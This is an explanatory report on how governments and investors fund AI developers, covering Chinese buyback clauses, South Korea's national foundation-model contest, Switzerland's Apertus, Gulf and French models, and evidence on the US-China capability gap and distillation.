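Chinese company law gives investors a reason to pursue founders. Before a company can buy back its shares, it must formally reduce its capital, which means notifying creditors and getting approval from shareholders, often all of them. A struggling company may not cooperate. Courts are cautious about claims against the company but generally uphold those against a founder who signed the buyback clause. In the United States, a company can buy back shares only if it has enough surplus. Investors there rely more on board seats, funding in stages and founders' concern for their reputation. American founders whose companies fail usually lose their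 shares and jobs, but don't have to repay investors.

Chinese founders who can't repay investors under redemption clauses may lose their personal assets, face travel restrictions and end up on a national debtor blacklist. China has no national personal bankruptcy law that would eventually clear the debt. Investors used these clauses much less during the boom, and a founder quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist* recalled that investors had promised verbally never to enforce them. As listings became harder, exits through redemption nearly tripled to 641 in 2023, Malaya reported.

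Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court added to the rush by giving investors six months to use a buyback right after a company misses its target. Investors who wait longer may lose the right, and those who see others claiming have reason to claim before the company's money runs out. A company that could have repaid one investor may collapse if all of its investors claim at once.

Courts supported investors in more than 82% of buyback disputes, but only 4.62% ended in full repayment, according to findings by the law firm Lifeng Partners reported in Caixin. A founder can therefore be ruined without the investor being fully repaid.

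Some founders avoid these terms. The lawyer Zhen Liu said in Gunderson Dettmer's *Head of China Practice, Zhen Liu, Interviewed by Mergermarket* that founders were not personally liable for redemption in 99% of the deals she had done through offshore companies, although some dollar investors had recently begun to ask for personal liability. The investors who backed DeepSeek in June accepted a five-year lock-up instead of an early exit. Founders who need yuan and have few other offers are the most exposed.

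Supporters of redemption clauses say they encourage founders to work hard and make honest forecasts. In the model, they would also deter poor projects, because failure becomes very costly to the founder. But the same threat discourages ambitious projects. A founder might have to choose between a modest product that will almost certainly allow a stock-exchange listing and a new kind of AI model with a one-in-five chance of making the company hugely valuable. The second option may well be worth trying if the founder isn't personally liable, but personal liability would bring a four-in-five chance of owing tens of millions of yuan, perhaps for life.

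The clauses can also make investors careless. Caixin's *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (2024) reports that many now prioritize securing buyback rights over examining the company. They rely on founders to cover their losses, though most founders can't.

### Rules that let officials lose money

State funds have had another reason to pursue founders, as an official who writes off an investment may have to explain the loss of public money. The State Council's January 2025 order told officials not to judge a fund by one project or one year, and called for tolerance of normal investment risk. It also encouraged local governments not to hold losses against officials who had followed the rules and done their work properly.

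Judging the fund as a whole matters a great deal in venture capital, where a few successes usually pay for many failures. Suppose a fund puts 10 million yuan into each of ten companies. Seven fail completely, two return what the fund paid and one returns 120 million. The fund has made a profit of 40 million yuan, but anyone reviewing it project by project would count seven losses.

Tolerating losses can harden the budget constraint. An official who will be punished for a failed investment has a reason to keep funding a dying company, because the loss doesn't show until the company closes. If the rules excuse honest mistakes, the official can stop funding it. The new tolerance would be dangerous if founders took it as a promise of more money.

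The rules haven't yet relieved the pressure on founders. In February 2026, a year after the order, investors were triggering buyback clauses far more often than in good times, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). Industry guidance urged them to be "reasonable" and consider more flexible ways to exit. But fund managers still have to return money to their own investors by the same deadlines, even when officials are excused from blame.

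## Contests, public labs and sovereign wealth: how other governments fund AI models

A funder's threat to stop paying is more believable if the funder announces the cut in advance. In 2025, South Korea's science ministry began supporting five teams of AI developers and told them it would drop one every six months.

The United States and China have enormous home markets as well as public money, so comparing the two can't show how much the public money matters. Its effect is easier to see in smaller countries. South Korea uses a contest, Switzerland has built a model in its public universities, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia work through state-owned companies, and France supports a private start-up, Mistral.

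### How the Korean contest works

South Korea wants a "national foundation model", a general-purpose model that its companies and public agencies can use without depending on a foreign supplier. The original target was for the model to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

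In August 2025 the ministry chose consortia led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (a games company's subsidiary) and the start-up Upstage. It judged applicants on their technical record, goals, strategy and likely contribution to the economy. It also gave credit for promises to let other companies use the models commercially, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*.

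The Korea Times (2025) reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* that the five teams were to share support worth 200 billion won, or about $150 million. Much of it was access to Nvidia chips. A team could use 512 B200s or 1,024 of the older H100s. Each team also got 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, plus a share of jointly purchased data and broadcast video. The government agreed to pay the salaries of researchers Upstage recruited abroad. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no chips at first because the ministry was already paying them to supply chips to the others.

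In return, the teams had to train their own models and submit them for evaluation. The government took no shares.

### What counts as a Korean model

The first evaluation, in January 2026, allotted up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for the opinions of 49 specialist users. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. NC AI scored too low on the benchmarks to continue.

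Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks, but the ministry disqualified it for lack of originality. Its model used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder turns images and sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver had left the encoder's weights, the values it learned in training, unchanged, but the ministry required teams to start from fresh weights and do the training themselves. Naver replied that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed part was small, but by then the evaluation had ended, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026).

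Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in DigitalToday's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that the ministry should instead test whether Korea has the right to modify and run a model independently. Naver could do both with Alibaba's encoder because the licence allowed free use, and Alibaba couldn't take back a copy that Naver had already downloaded. But Alibaba could stop publishing new encoders, and a country that had always borrowed them would then have to learn to train its own. The ministry was paying for companies to gain that experience.

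Upstage faced a more serious accusation on 1 January, when the head of another Korean AI company claimed that it had derived its model from one by China's Zhipu. He had found a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the numbers passing through a model. Upstage opened its training records at a public session the next day, and the accuser apologised the day after, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

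Upstage's chief executive said any two such models would look alike when measured by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. A simple calculation supports him. If two unrelated models each have LayerNorm values that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their similarity would be about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2²), or 96%. The training records were much better evidence, because they showed the model being built.

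The ministry had planned to eliminate only one team in January but lost two, so it held another selection to fill the empty place. Naver, NC AI and Kakao, which had failed to get in the first time, declined to apply. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up that had also lost in 2025. It promised to release its model's weights and code, and received 768 B200 chips, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*.

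### The best benchmark score goes home

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, although its model had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. The ministry published only averages and gaps from its own evaluation, which Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

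| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The index, scored out of 100, made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Motif complained that this scaling had cut its 16-point lead over LG to about four. A team that came last with users could lose 5 points, enough to cancel that lead. The ministry said Motif had done worse on usability and practical application.

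These criteria are reasonable if the aim is a model that Korean businesses will adopt, but they also favour teams that already have customers. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for putting its model into the web portal Daum. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were testing, and wanted the detailed scores. The ministry dismissed Motif's objection in September.

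Some people had suspected teams of tuning their models to the benchmarks. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* that the ministry raised this with Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation. A panel of 185 members of the public also took part for the first time. Its votes were worth 10 points and did not change who was eliminated.

### From grants to shares

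LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are in the third round, each with about 1,000 B200 chips. Renting that many chips for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027 and says it will keep supporting them as planned.

By then the finalists may no longer be the government's main project. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, told reporters that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had made officials doubt their plan. In answers printed by ZDNet Korea, he said companies and experts agreed that the competition had moved to another level, and that the existing project was too small a response.

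On 2 December, South Korea's parliament passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) for an AI model on par with the world's best, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). The ministry's September proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won of this for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had first considered giving the work to the contest's two winners. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* (서, 2026) reports that Bae told parliament in October that giving ten times as many chips to particular companies would look like favouritism. The ministry therefore plans a new competition, open to companies outside the contest. It will buy shares instead of giving grants, and private investors must put in matching money. One opposition member expects the private share to be 11 trillion won and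 fears that the government will pressure companies to contribute.

The new programme makes South Korea's approach more like China's, and it weakens the pressure that the threat of elimination puts on teams. The government can easily drop a team that has received $30 million of computing, but Bae told parliament that failure of the larger project could seriously affect the whole economy. That risk would make it hard for any minister to stop funding it.

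The new programme may also leave the contest's winners without a purpose. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said companies and agencies would choose the stronger model if the programme succeeded (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

Few Korean developers have built on the domestic models so far. Of the 1,845 models they published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% were based on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on Korean ones (Lee, 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). These figures don't measure how many people use each model, and three of the contest's latest entries came out too late to affect them much. To create demand for Korean models, the government also plans to spend 250 billion won in 2027 on a chatbot and other AI services for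 the public that run on them (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*).

### Switzerland's public model

Switzerland developed the Apertus model at public institutions rather than through a contest. Researchers at its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The centre's Alps machine has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, which the state had bought for science in general. The team needed an allocation of time on it, much as climate scientists would.

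Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Its developers published the weights, training code, data preparation methods and intermediate versions, so researchers can check what the model learned from. Most open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come with far less. The training data also excludes websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect their pages, even when the developers' copy predated the request.

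These choices put Apertus at a disadvantage. Commercial labs can train on data they don't want to disclose and on the answers of stronger models, and the Apertus team gave up some of that material. About 40% of its training data was also in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which count for little on standard benchmarks. In their technical report, the developers compared Apertus mainly with other fully open models, where it did well, and did not present it as a rival to the best commercial models.

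According to the same report, training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost $18 million, about what OpenAI spent on computing every ten hours in 2025. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the smaller version.

### State companies in the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the government owns the developer, so no outside judge chooses who gets the money. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body, began releasing its Falcon models in 2023. Falcon 180B, the largest of the early ones, took about 7 million chip-hours to train on rented Amazon machines and was among the strongest open-weight models of its time. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to run data centres and develop Arabic models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin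 Salman chairs Humain.

These developers answer to a small group of rulers, who can wait a long time for a profit but can also change direction without explaining why. The rulers have been less strict about originality than South Korea. In 2025 Abu Dhabi's AI university and the technology group G42 presented K2 Think, a reasoning model that the Korean ministry would have disqualified because it was built on Alibaba's Qwen.

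The Gulf states also buy into the American labs they compete with. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that helped found Stargate, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Humain invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026, shortly before xAI became part of SpaceX. These stakes mean the two countries could still profit from American models if their own fall behind.

Such stakes probably bring little direct control, since investors in the leading labs have had weak voting rights. Even so, in a 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepted that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but thought it would be hard to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted the investors' role to be purely financial.

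Gulf governments fund AI companies, but the American government sets many of the conditions they must meet, because it decides whether the Gulf can have advanced chips. Under a May 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. That November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Much of the capacity planned in Abu Dhabi is for American customers, including OpenAI, so local model developers can use less of it than the size of the data centres suggests.

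### France's private champion

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is mainly market-funded. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The chip-equipment maker ASML supplied €1.3 billion of the funding. The French public investment bank, Bpifrance, was one of the smaller investors and had backed Mistral since its first round.

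Mistral has also received other forms of public help. It used time on Leonardo, a European public supercomputer in Italy, for its first model. France's armed forces ministry has signed a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on French-controlled systems. President Macron has urged television viewers to download the company's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In late 2023, during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral had lobbied for this with help from a former French digital minister who was an adviser and shareholder. The final law kept binding rules but eased some of them for open-weight models.

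Mistral appears to owe the state little in return. It has published many models by choice and kept others private. Two months after the AI Act negotiations ended, it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed European politicians who had defended it as an alternative to American companies. The French government could have required more if it had provided more of the money.

### Quality, cost and computing power

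The Korean ministry said in August 2026 that Motif's score of 47 was the tenth highest in the world and the best from any country except the United States and China. That puts Motif ahead of every Swiss, Gulf and French model then on the index, but it doesn't show how the other three Korean teams compared with Mistral. Older scores are a poor basis for that comparison because Artificial Analysis revises its tests. In June, Upstage quoted a score of 44.4 for a preview of its model, according to DigitalToday, but its August entry scored 37.

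Cost is harder to compare, since no government publishes a full account. Computing power is easier.

| Project | Chips |
|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, UAE, 2023 | up to 4,096 A100s |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland, 2025 | up to 4,096 GH200s |
| Mistral Large 3, France, 2025 | 3,000 H200s |
| Each Korean team, late 2026 | about 1,000 B200s |
| Korean frontier programme, from 2027 | 10,000 of the Vera Rubin generation |

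The newer chips are several times faster than the A100, so the Korean teams are less far behind the others in computing power than in number of chips. All of these teams are far behind the leading labs. By 2025, xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at its site in Memphis. Six months of chips for one Korean team cost about as much as OpenAI spent on computing every 16 hours that year.

Four cases can't isolate the effect of state money. The countries differ in wealth, talent and aims, and nobody knows what the same teams would have built without help. Governments that paid for a model and got nothing useful are also less likely to attract attention. But state ownership can't explain why both Apertus and Mistral fell short of the frontier, because Apertus was almost entirely public and Mistral almost entirely private. A shortage of computing power explains all four cases better, although DeepSeek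 came much closer to the American labs despite restricted access to chips.

South Korea's new programme will test whether computing power was the main obstacle. If it was, a Korean team with ten times as many chips should close much of the gap. But the leading labs will be adding chips in the meantime, and $3.4 billion would have paid for only about 11 weeks of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

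## What state funding has bought: evidence on innovation and waste

South Korea's government expects the country's companies and public agencies to benefit from a national model, whoever makes the profit. Economists use a similar argument to justify public money for research. A company that pays for research can sell the result, but competitors copy its ideas, its engineers move to other firms and its customers often gain more than they pay. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, cites an estimate that research spending returns about 60% a year to society as a whole but only 15% to the company that pays for it.

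Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 60 a year to society, of which the company gets 15. Investors who want a 20% annual return won't fund it. If the government pays 25 of the cost, the company earns 15 a year on the other 75, which is 20%, and society gets a project worth 60 a year. But if the investors would have accepted 12%, they would have funded the whole project anyway, and the subsidy achieves nothing.

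Investors may also turn down good research because they can't judge it, since inventors who explain an idea fully risk losing it. Lenders may refuse because an unfinished experiment provides no collateral.

The leading American labs have had no trouble finding investors. A commentary in Caixin Global argues that the American stock market acts as a subsidy, because excited investors put more into AI than their returns justify and so make up for the usual shortage of research money. China has no such market, so the commentary calls for the state to provide the money and accepts that some projects will be duplicated.

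### Inventors before and after an AI policy

Liu, Moshirian, Nanda and Xu tested whether governments encourage research that private investors avoid. They gathered 1.57 million AI patent applications from 2006 to 2019 and recorded when each of 42 countries adopted its first national AI policy. They compared how inventors' work changed after a policy with how it changed over the same years in countries that didn't have one yet.

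AI patenting was growing almost everywhere, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made every policy look successful. Suppose two groups of inventors each file 100 applications a year. One group then comes under a new policy and files 120, while the other files 132. The policy's estimated effect is a 9% fall, about the size Liu and colleagues found, even though the first group is filing more than before.

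A patent counted as novel if no other application filed that year closely resembled it. On average, about a quarter of an inventor's patents were novel, and a policy raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. Novel patents were about 30% more likely than others to receive no citations, but about twice as likely to be among the most-cited 0.1%.

Inventors' output began to recover about three years after a policy. By the eighth year, they were producing more of the most-cited 1% of patents than the comparison group, though still fewer patents overall. This later recovery is weak evidence about China, because only countries with a policy by 2011 have eight years of data. The United States had a robotics programme by then, but China's first AI plan came in 2016, so it has only three years of data.

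A move towards riskier research can't explain the whole decline either. The average patent received 30% fewer citations after a policy. Novel patents normally receive slightly more citations than others, so filing more of them should have raised the average a little. Several European countries also filed fewer patents, including fewer novel ones. Liu and colleagues accept that there may be other causes.

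The results depended on who received the support. After policies aimed at universities and public researchers, inventors filed fewer patents but more novel ones. Policies for small firms had the opposite effect, and those for large firms reduced both the number of patents and their novelty. China mostly funds companies directly, which may increase the number of AI products more than their novelty. That would fit the finding by Beraja and colleagues that state-backed firms registered many more software products after the investment.

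Patents are a poor guide to frontier models. The patent data end three years before ChatGPT's release. Labs keep many of their best methods secret or publish them as papers, and a patent doesn't show that its owner can train a large model. In 2019 China filed about half of the world's AI patent applications and the United States a fifth. Yet every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

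### China's 130 language models

After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese companies rushed to build their own versions. Wang reports that by mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40% of the world's total, and that many were nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power".

The wasted chips probably mattered more than the money. If each of the 130 models had cost 100 million yuan to train, the total would have been 13 billion yuan, less than a sixth of Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. But export controls made the best chips hard to replace, and while a company was using them to train another chatbot, a better lab couldn't use them.

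The developers then cut the prices they charged businesses by more than 90%. Customers on China's public clouds used 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in all of 2024 and almost ten times the 2024 rate. If prices fell by 90% over the same period, developers were doing ten times the work for about the same revenue. Consumers mostly pay nothing. Baidu stopped charging them for its Ernie 4.0 model in April 2025 (Zhao, 2026, *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*).

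The closure of about 80,000 AI companies in two years is weaker evidence of waste, because many were probably tiny and few could have been training language models.

It is also unclear how much of the duplication the state caused. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance could pay for their own models, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund didn't exist until 2025. Government plans more clearly influenced data centres, many of which stood idle, and humanoid robots, which more than 150 manufacturers were making within two years of the ministry's guidelines. Some of the promised state money never arrived. Zhao cites a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that guidance funds have historically paid out only about half of what they announced.

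The Communist Party's Politburo has since begun a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition in which everyone works harder for shrinking returns. The planning agency, the NDRC, told local governments to stop copying one another's investments and tightened approvals for new data centres. Companies signed pledges, and officials arranged a few mergers and drafted a ban on selling below cost.

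Wang sees no meaningful results so far. Many observers doubt that the government will push hard, because cheap models help it spread AI through the economy. The ban would also be hard to apply. An extra answer from an idle chip costs very little, so whether a price is below cost depends on how much of the training cost officials include.

### Are AI models like electric cars?

Wang argues that China can waste investors' money and still build a strong industry, as it did with electric cars. About 500 electric-car ventures started between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easy access to production licences. Roughly 400 closed after the government began withdrawing subsidies in 2020. The survivors had learned to make cars cheaply enough to undersell foreign rivals. In 2025 BYD sold about 38% more battery-electric cars than Tesla.

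The 400 failures may not have been necessary. BYD was already making cars before the boom, and it might have done as well against 50 competitors as against 500. But a government can't know in advance which companies will succeed, and the failed ones left behind trained workers and a larger network of suppliers.

AI resembles this in some ways. Engineers from a failed lab can join a better one, and the price war has pushed developers to find cheaper ways of running models. In February 2026, for the first time, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used more tokens from Chinese models than from American ones.

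China also has enough AI companies to stay near the frontier even if one or two failed, as Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. New competitors can come from unexpected places. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter.

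But duplication is more wasteful in AI than in carmaking. A second car factory produces more cars, but a second model of the same quality adds much less, because the first can serve everyone if there are enough chips to run it. A car factory can also produce for many years, while a language model may be out of date in months. And a weak carmaker can survive by selling cheap cars to people who can't afford good ones, whereas AI customers can often switch to a better model by changing a few lines of code.

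Electric-car makers also gained from Chinese batteries, which improved as production grew. AI labs depend on chips in a similar way, but Chinese factories still can't make enough advanced ones. If ten carmakers each order 1,000 batteries, their supplier gets the experience of making 10,000. But if ten labs split 10,000 advanced chips equally, each can train only a modest model, because a lab might need all 10,000 to reach the frontier.

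The comparison works better for products built with AI, such as robots, cleaning machines and driverless taxis. Their makers can use China's existing factories and suppliers, and each unit sold helps lower the cost of the next.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

In March 2026, Chinese models appeared to be very close to American ones, though they should be far behind if Chinese funding were mostly waste. Stanford HAI put the gap between the best models from each country at 2.7%, which Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported as near parity. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October,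 also as a record low.

These percentages can't be compared with each other, and a small one doesn't always mean that two models are nearly equal. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On its scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's score was 37% lower. But the scale has no natural zero, so CAISI could add 10,000 to every score without changing the odds, and the gap would shrink to 4%.

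A gap measured in months is easier to understand. CAISI, Epoch AI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each estimate one.

| Chinese model | Tested by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 (from 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | DeepSeek | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI (2026) | about 6 |
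| GLM-5.2, hacking tasks only | UK AISI | 4 to 7 |

The two results for DeepSeek V4 differ because DeepSeek chose its own tests. CAISI fixed its list of tests beforehand and included two sets of questions that weren't public, so developers were much less likely to have trained on them. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics competitions but scored 44% on a private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, however, was more favourable to China.

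The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the method, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Suppose American models score 80 in January and 90 in May, and a Chinese model scores 85 in September. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model and four if measured from the May model. Fitting a trend line gives a figure in between.

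The high point for Chinese labs came in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Only two American models ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. By December, the best Chinese model ranked twelfth with 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026).

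Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) compares this 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January. The gap grew partly because Artificial Analysis changed its test in late October, adding harder software and research tasks and more unpublished questions. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth on the old version fell sharply on the new one, although the model had not become worse.

But the gap on the new test also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1. So 6 of the 14 extra points reflect newer models. The other 8 reflect both the harder test and any progress each side made between January and October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, which would be within the range Epoch AI has recorded since 2023.

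Some Chinese models have lost their price advantage as well. In the spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In December, GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01.

### What kept the gap narrow

DeepSeek's parent hedge fund paid for DeepSeek V4. The model was out by April 2026, two months before DeepSeek accepted outside money, so state shareholders don't deserve credit for it. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance also had large profits to draw on. Private money therefore explains much of how the Chinese labs came close to their American rivals, although the Chinese labs had far less of it.

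The state may have contributed more through education. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and Chinese researchers wrote 41% of leading AI papers, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by Caixin Global. Such support takes decades to produce results and doesn't appear in counts of AI investment. Nobody has measured how much of the labs' success it explains.

Government policy has also held the labs back. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

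With fewer chips, Chinese labs relied on efficient designs such as mixture of experts, which lets DeepSeek-V3 use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Another method reduces the work of attention, the step in which a model computes how each token relates to the others. In a text of 100,000 tokens, comparing every token with every other takes 10 billion comparisons. Comparing each token with only the 2,000 most relevant ones cuts that to 200 million, plus the work of choosing them.

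The labs have described many of these methods in technical reports, so outsiders can check that they work. The methods can help a lab with few chips keep up, but they are unlikely to give it a lasting lead because American labs can adopt them too.

The most disputed explanation is distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. It gives a lab the results of expensive research without the cost of the failed experiments. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and four other Chinese companies of buying subscriptions in bulk to do this. The agencies said it had let DeepSeek understate its training costs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reported distillation, though they have a commercial interest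 in the question.

Tests of Kimi K3 offer some indirect evidence of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Kimi K3 did very well on general benchmarks. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes this result as consistent with distillation. American labs restrict requests for attack code, so a lab that copied their models' answers would find few examples to learn from. However, a model would show the same weakness if its lab had put less effort into hacking skills.

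Brookings considers distillation only a partial explanation, because the Chinese labs have also made genuine technical advances. To the extent that distillation helped, American investors unintentionally paid for some of China's progress. The lab that paid for the research couldn't keep all the benefit, and economists use this kind of spillover to justify public funding. A follower can therefore stay close to the leader on a small budget without spending its money any better.

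American labs have since made their models harder to copy, and the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has grown, as one would expect if distillation had been important. But American labs also released several new models that autumn and had many more chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has computing power equal to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

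钛媒体 suggests that AI systems that help develop their successors may now be widening the gap. According to Huxiu, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1% to 26%. A lab that can use chips to do researchers' work gains more from each additional chip, so a large funding advantage could matter more than it did in 2025.

### Has the United States spent too much?

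If Chinese labs could stay within months of the frontier on far less money, American investors may have overspent. AI investment accounted for nearly half of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Caixin Global commentary, which warns of a crash like the one after the internet boom. Brookings worries that data centres are raising electricity prices and drawing money from other parts of the economy.

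A narrow gap doesn't prove this, because much of the American spending pays for running models for customers. A lab that copies a rival's methods still needs the chips to answer millions of questions a day. Rapid revenue growth also suggests that many of these chips are in use. The leading lab also has to pay for experiments that fail, while the labs behind it can learn from the ones that worked.

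American companies duplicate work as well. In December the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within 3 points of each other on the Artificial Analysis index, and each company had paid for its own training and research. Competition among them keeps prices down and protects customers if one fails. Supporters of China's crowded market cite the same benefits. The United States has fewer duplicate models, but each costs far more.

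Private investors can also overpay in China. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI (2026). That is about 620 times its 2025 revenue, although revenue had been doubling every year. Anthropic listed at 22 times its annualised revenue.

Overinvestment can leave something useful behind, but much of an AI data centre loses its value quickly. Suppose one costs $100 billion, of which $60 billion is for chips that last five years. If the owner fails after two years and a buyer takes two more years to find customers, the chips have a fifth of their life left and are worth about $12 billion. The buildings and power connections should last much longer.

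When American investors lose money this way, most of the losses will show up in share prices and company accounts. China's losses are harder to count because the mandates DiPippo and colleagues describe leave companies to bear much of the cost, which doesn't appear in any public budget.

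## Why some labs publish their models and others do not

Releasing a model for free download makes it harder for the developer to earn back the cost of training. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish their best models anyway, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs and keep the files secret. State backing alone does not seem to explain this difference, because DeepSeek had published models for more than two years before it took any state money, and Chinese companies under the same government have made different choices about publishing.

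### Degrees of openness

A trained model is mainly a very large file of weights, or parameters. A lab can keep the file private, share it, or share it with everything used to make it.

| What the lab offers | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access through an app or a programming interface | Send requests on the lab's terms | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max |
| Weights | Run, study and retrain the model on their own computers | DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 |
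| Weights, training data and code | Also check what the model learned from and repeat the training | Switzerland's Apertus, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo |

Most models described as open are released without their training data, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Their licences also differ. DeepSeek mostly uses the MIT licence, which lets people change and resell a model almost freely, while Meta's licence for its Llama models required the largest technology companies to ask permission to use them.

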